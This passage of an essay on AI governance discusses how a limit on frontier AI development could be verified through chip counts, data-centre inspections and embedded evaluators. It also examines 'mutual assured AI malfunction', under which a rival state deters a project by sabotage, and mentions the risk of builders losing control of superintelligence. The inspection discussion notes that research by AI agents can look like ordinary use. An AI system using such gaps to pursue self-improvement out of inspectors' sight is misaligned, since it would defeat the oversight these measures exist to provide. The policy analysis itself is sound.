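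Inspectors would also struggle to detect AI that was doing research. If they can monitor only electricity and network traffic, a thousand AI agents designing a better training method may look much like a thousand agents working for customers. A cap on large training runs would not restrict that research, although recursive self-improvement is what Amodei most wants to limit. Verifying that nobody is training a giant model is therefore much easier than verifying that companies are keeping research below a given speed.

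**Embedded evaluators** could fill part of this gap, because they could read research plans, talk to staff and ask what the agents were for. They could also tell outsiders about powerful models before a company released them, and Fudenberg and Koh found that this kind of early disclosure makes pacing easier to sustain. But evaluators see only what their hosts let them see. American bank supervisors had legal powers and worked inside the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis, yet they did not prevent it. Evaluators without such powers depend on the company's goodwill. White notes that in September Anthropic had decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing, even as it was inviting other evaluators in.

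Evaluators from a rival country could also be spies. Anthropic seems unlikely to give Chinese officials free access to its offices, or DeepSeek to give American officials the same. Both countries might more readily accept evaluators from neutral countries, or instruments that report only whether a facility is within the limit.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Large new stocks of chips | Old or smuggled chips, and better algorithms |
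| Inspecting data centres | Forbidden training runs at known sites | Secret sites, and research that looks like ordinary use |
| Embedded evaluators | Research plans, unreleased models and broken promises | Projects that the host hides from them |

Several imperfect methods may be enough to deter cheating. In Gan's example, a country gains nothing by cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%. Three independent methods that each had a 15% chance of catching it would together have a 39% chance. But the methods would not be fully independent, because one well-hidden building full of unregistered chips would defeat all three. Intelligence agencies would have to look for such buildings by other means, such as satellite images, electricity use and informers.

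Recent treaty drafts go beyond pacing and would forbid superintelligence until developers could build it safely. Their supporters accept that the United States would lose its technological lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that people would go without some useful AI. They think these drawbacks are smaller than the danger of a race. Some drafts would introduce the controls in stages, so that governments could gain experience with inspections before their survival depended on them.

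Premise 5 is too strong as a claim about large training runs, because inspectors could check many of them with methods engineers already understand. The premise is more plausible for AI research, and it will become more plausible for both if the computing needed for dangerous systems keeps falling. In 2026, governments had not tried to verify a limit on speed because they had not agreed on one.

### Stopping a rival by sabotage

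In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang explain how mutual assured AI malfunction, their scheme of deterrence by sabotage, could enforce restraint without a treaty. A threatened state would first spy on its rival's project to learn how far it had got. It could then damage the work secretly, for example by having an insider tamper with a training run. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort it could bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear in advance, so that neither side mistakes an attack on a data centre for the start of a general war. They also suggest building data centres far from cities.

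The proposal challenges the first premise in its original form, that if one state accepts the risks of building superintelligence, its rivals must do the same. A rival that can reliably stop the project has another choice, which may also be much cheaper because disrupting a training run takes fewer chips than competing with it. A country well behind in AI could therefore have a say in whether the leader continued.

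A very large prize puts this kind of deterrence under strain. Suppose success would be worth *V* to a state, and a project that its rival sabotaged would cost it *D*, both measured from today's position. If the project has a chance *q* of surviving, the attempt pays when

*q* > *D* / (*V* + *D*).

If the prize is as large as the loss, the state will try only if the project has a better than even chance of surviving. If the prize is ten times as large, a chance of just over 9% is enough, so sabotage would have to succeed about 91% of the time to discourage an attempt. Sabotage therefore has to be more reliable the more decisive superintelligence would be.

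Hendrycks and colleagues answer that a larger prize also gives the rival more reason to intervene, and to keep intervening. If the project succeeds, the rival may fall under another state's power, and if the builders lose control, the rival may be destroyed with them. If each act of sabotage has an even chance of stopping the project and the rival can try four times, the project has only about a 6% chance of surviving, which is low enough to deter a state even when the prize is ten times the loss from failure.

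With three attempts the chance rises to 12.5%, and the project is worth trying again. So the reply works if there is enough time. A large prize makes the rival more willing to attack, but it doesn't improve the rival's hackers or slow the project. During an intelligence explosion lasting a few weeks, the rival might get only one attempt. It would have to act before the explosion began, when a bid for superintelligence would be hardest to tell from an ordinary commercial project.

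Acting early risks war over a mistake. Bauschard cites a March 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Beijing might respond to signs that the United States was close to AGI by moving against Taiwan, attacking American interests or disrupting American AI work. He argues that an overwhelming American lead could make Chinese leaders think their chance to act was running out. The long lead that Amodei wants to use for safety work would look the same to Beijing as one that the United States intended to use for domination. Inspections would also reduce this danger, because a government that could see its rival keeping to a limit would have less reason to attack.

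The two countries are not equally exposed to sabotage. Bauschard reports estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China. That gives an attacker more targets, but also gives American companies more places to resume work. They could keep copies of a model in several data centres, so destroying one might delay a project without ending it. A state that relied on sabotage would have to be ready to repeat it, risking retaliation by a nuclear power each time, unless the two sides used the delay to agree on a limit.
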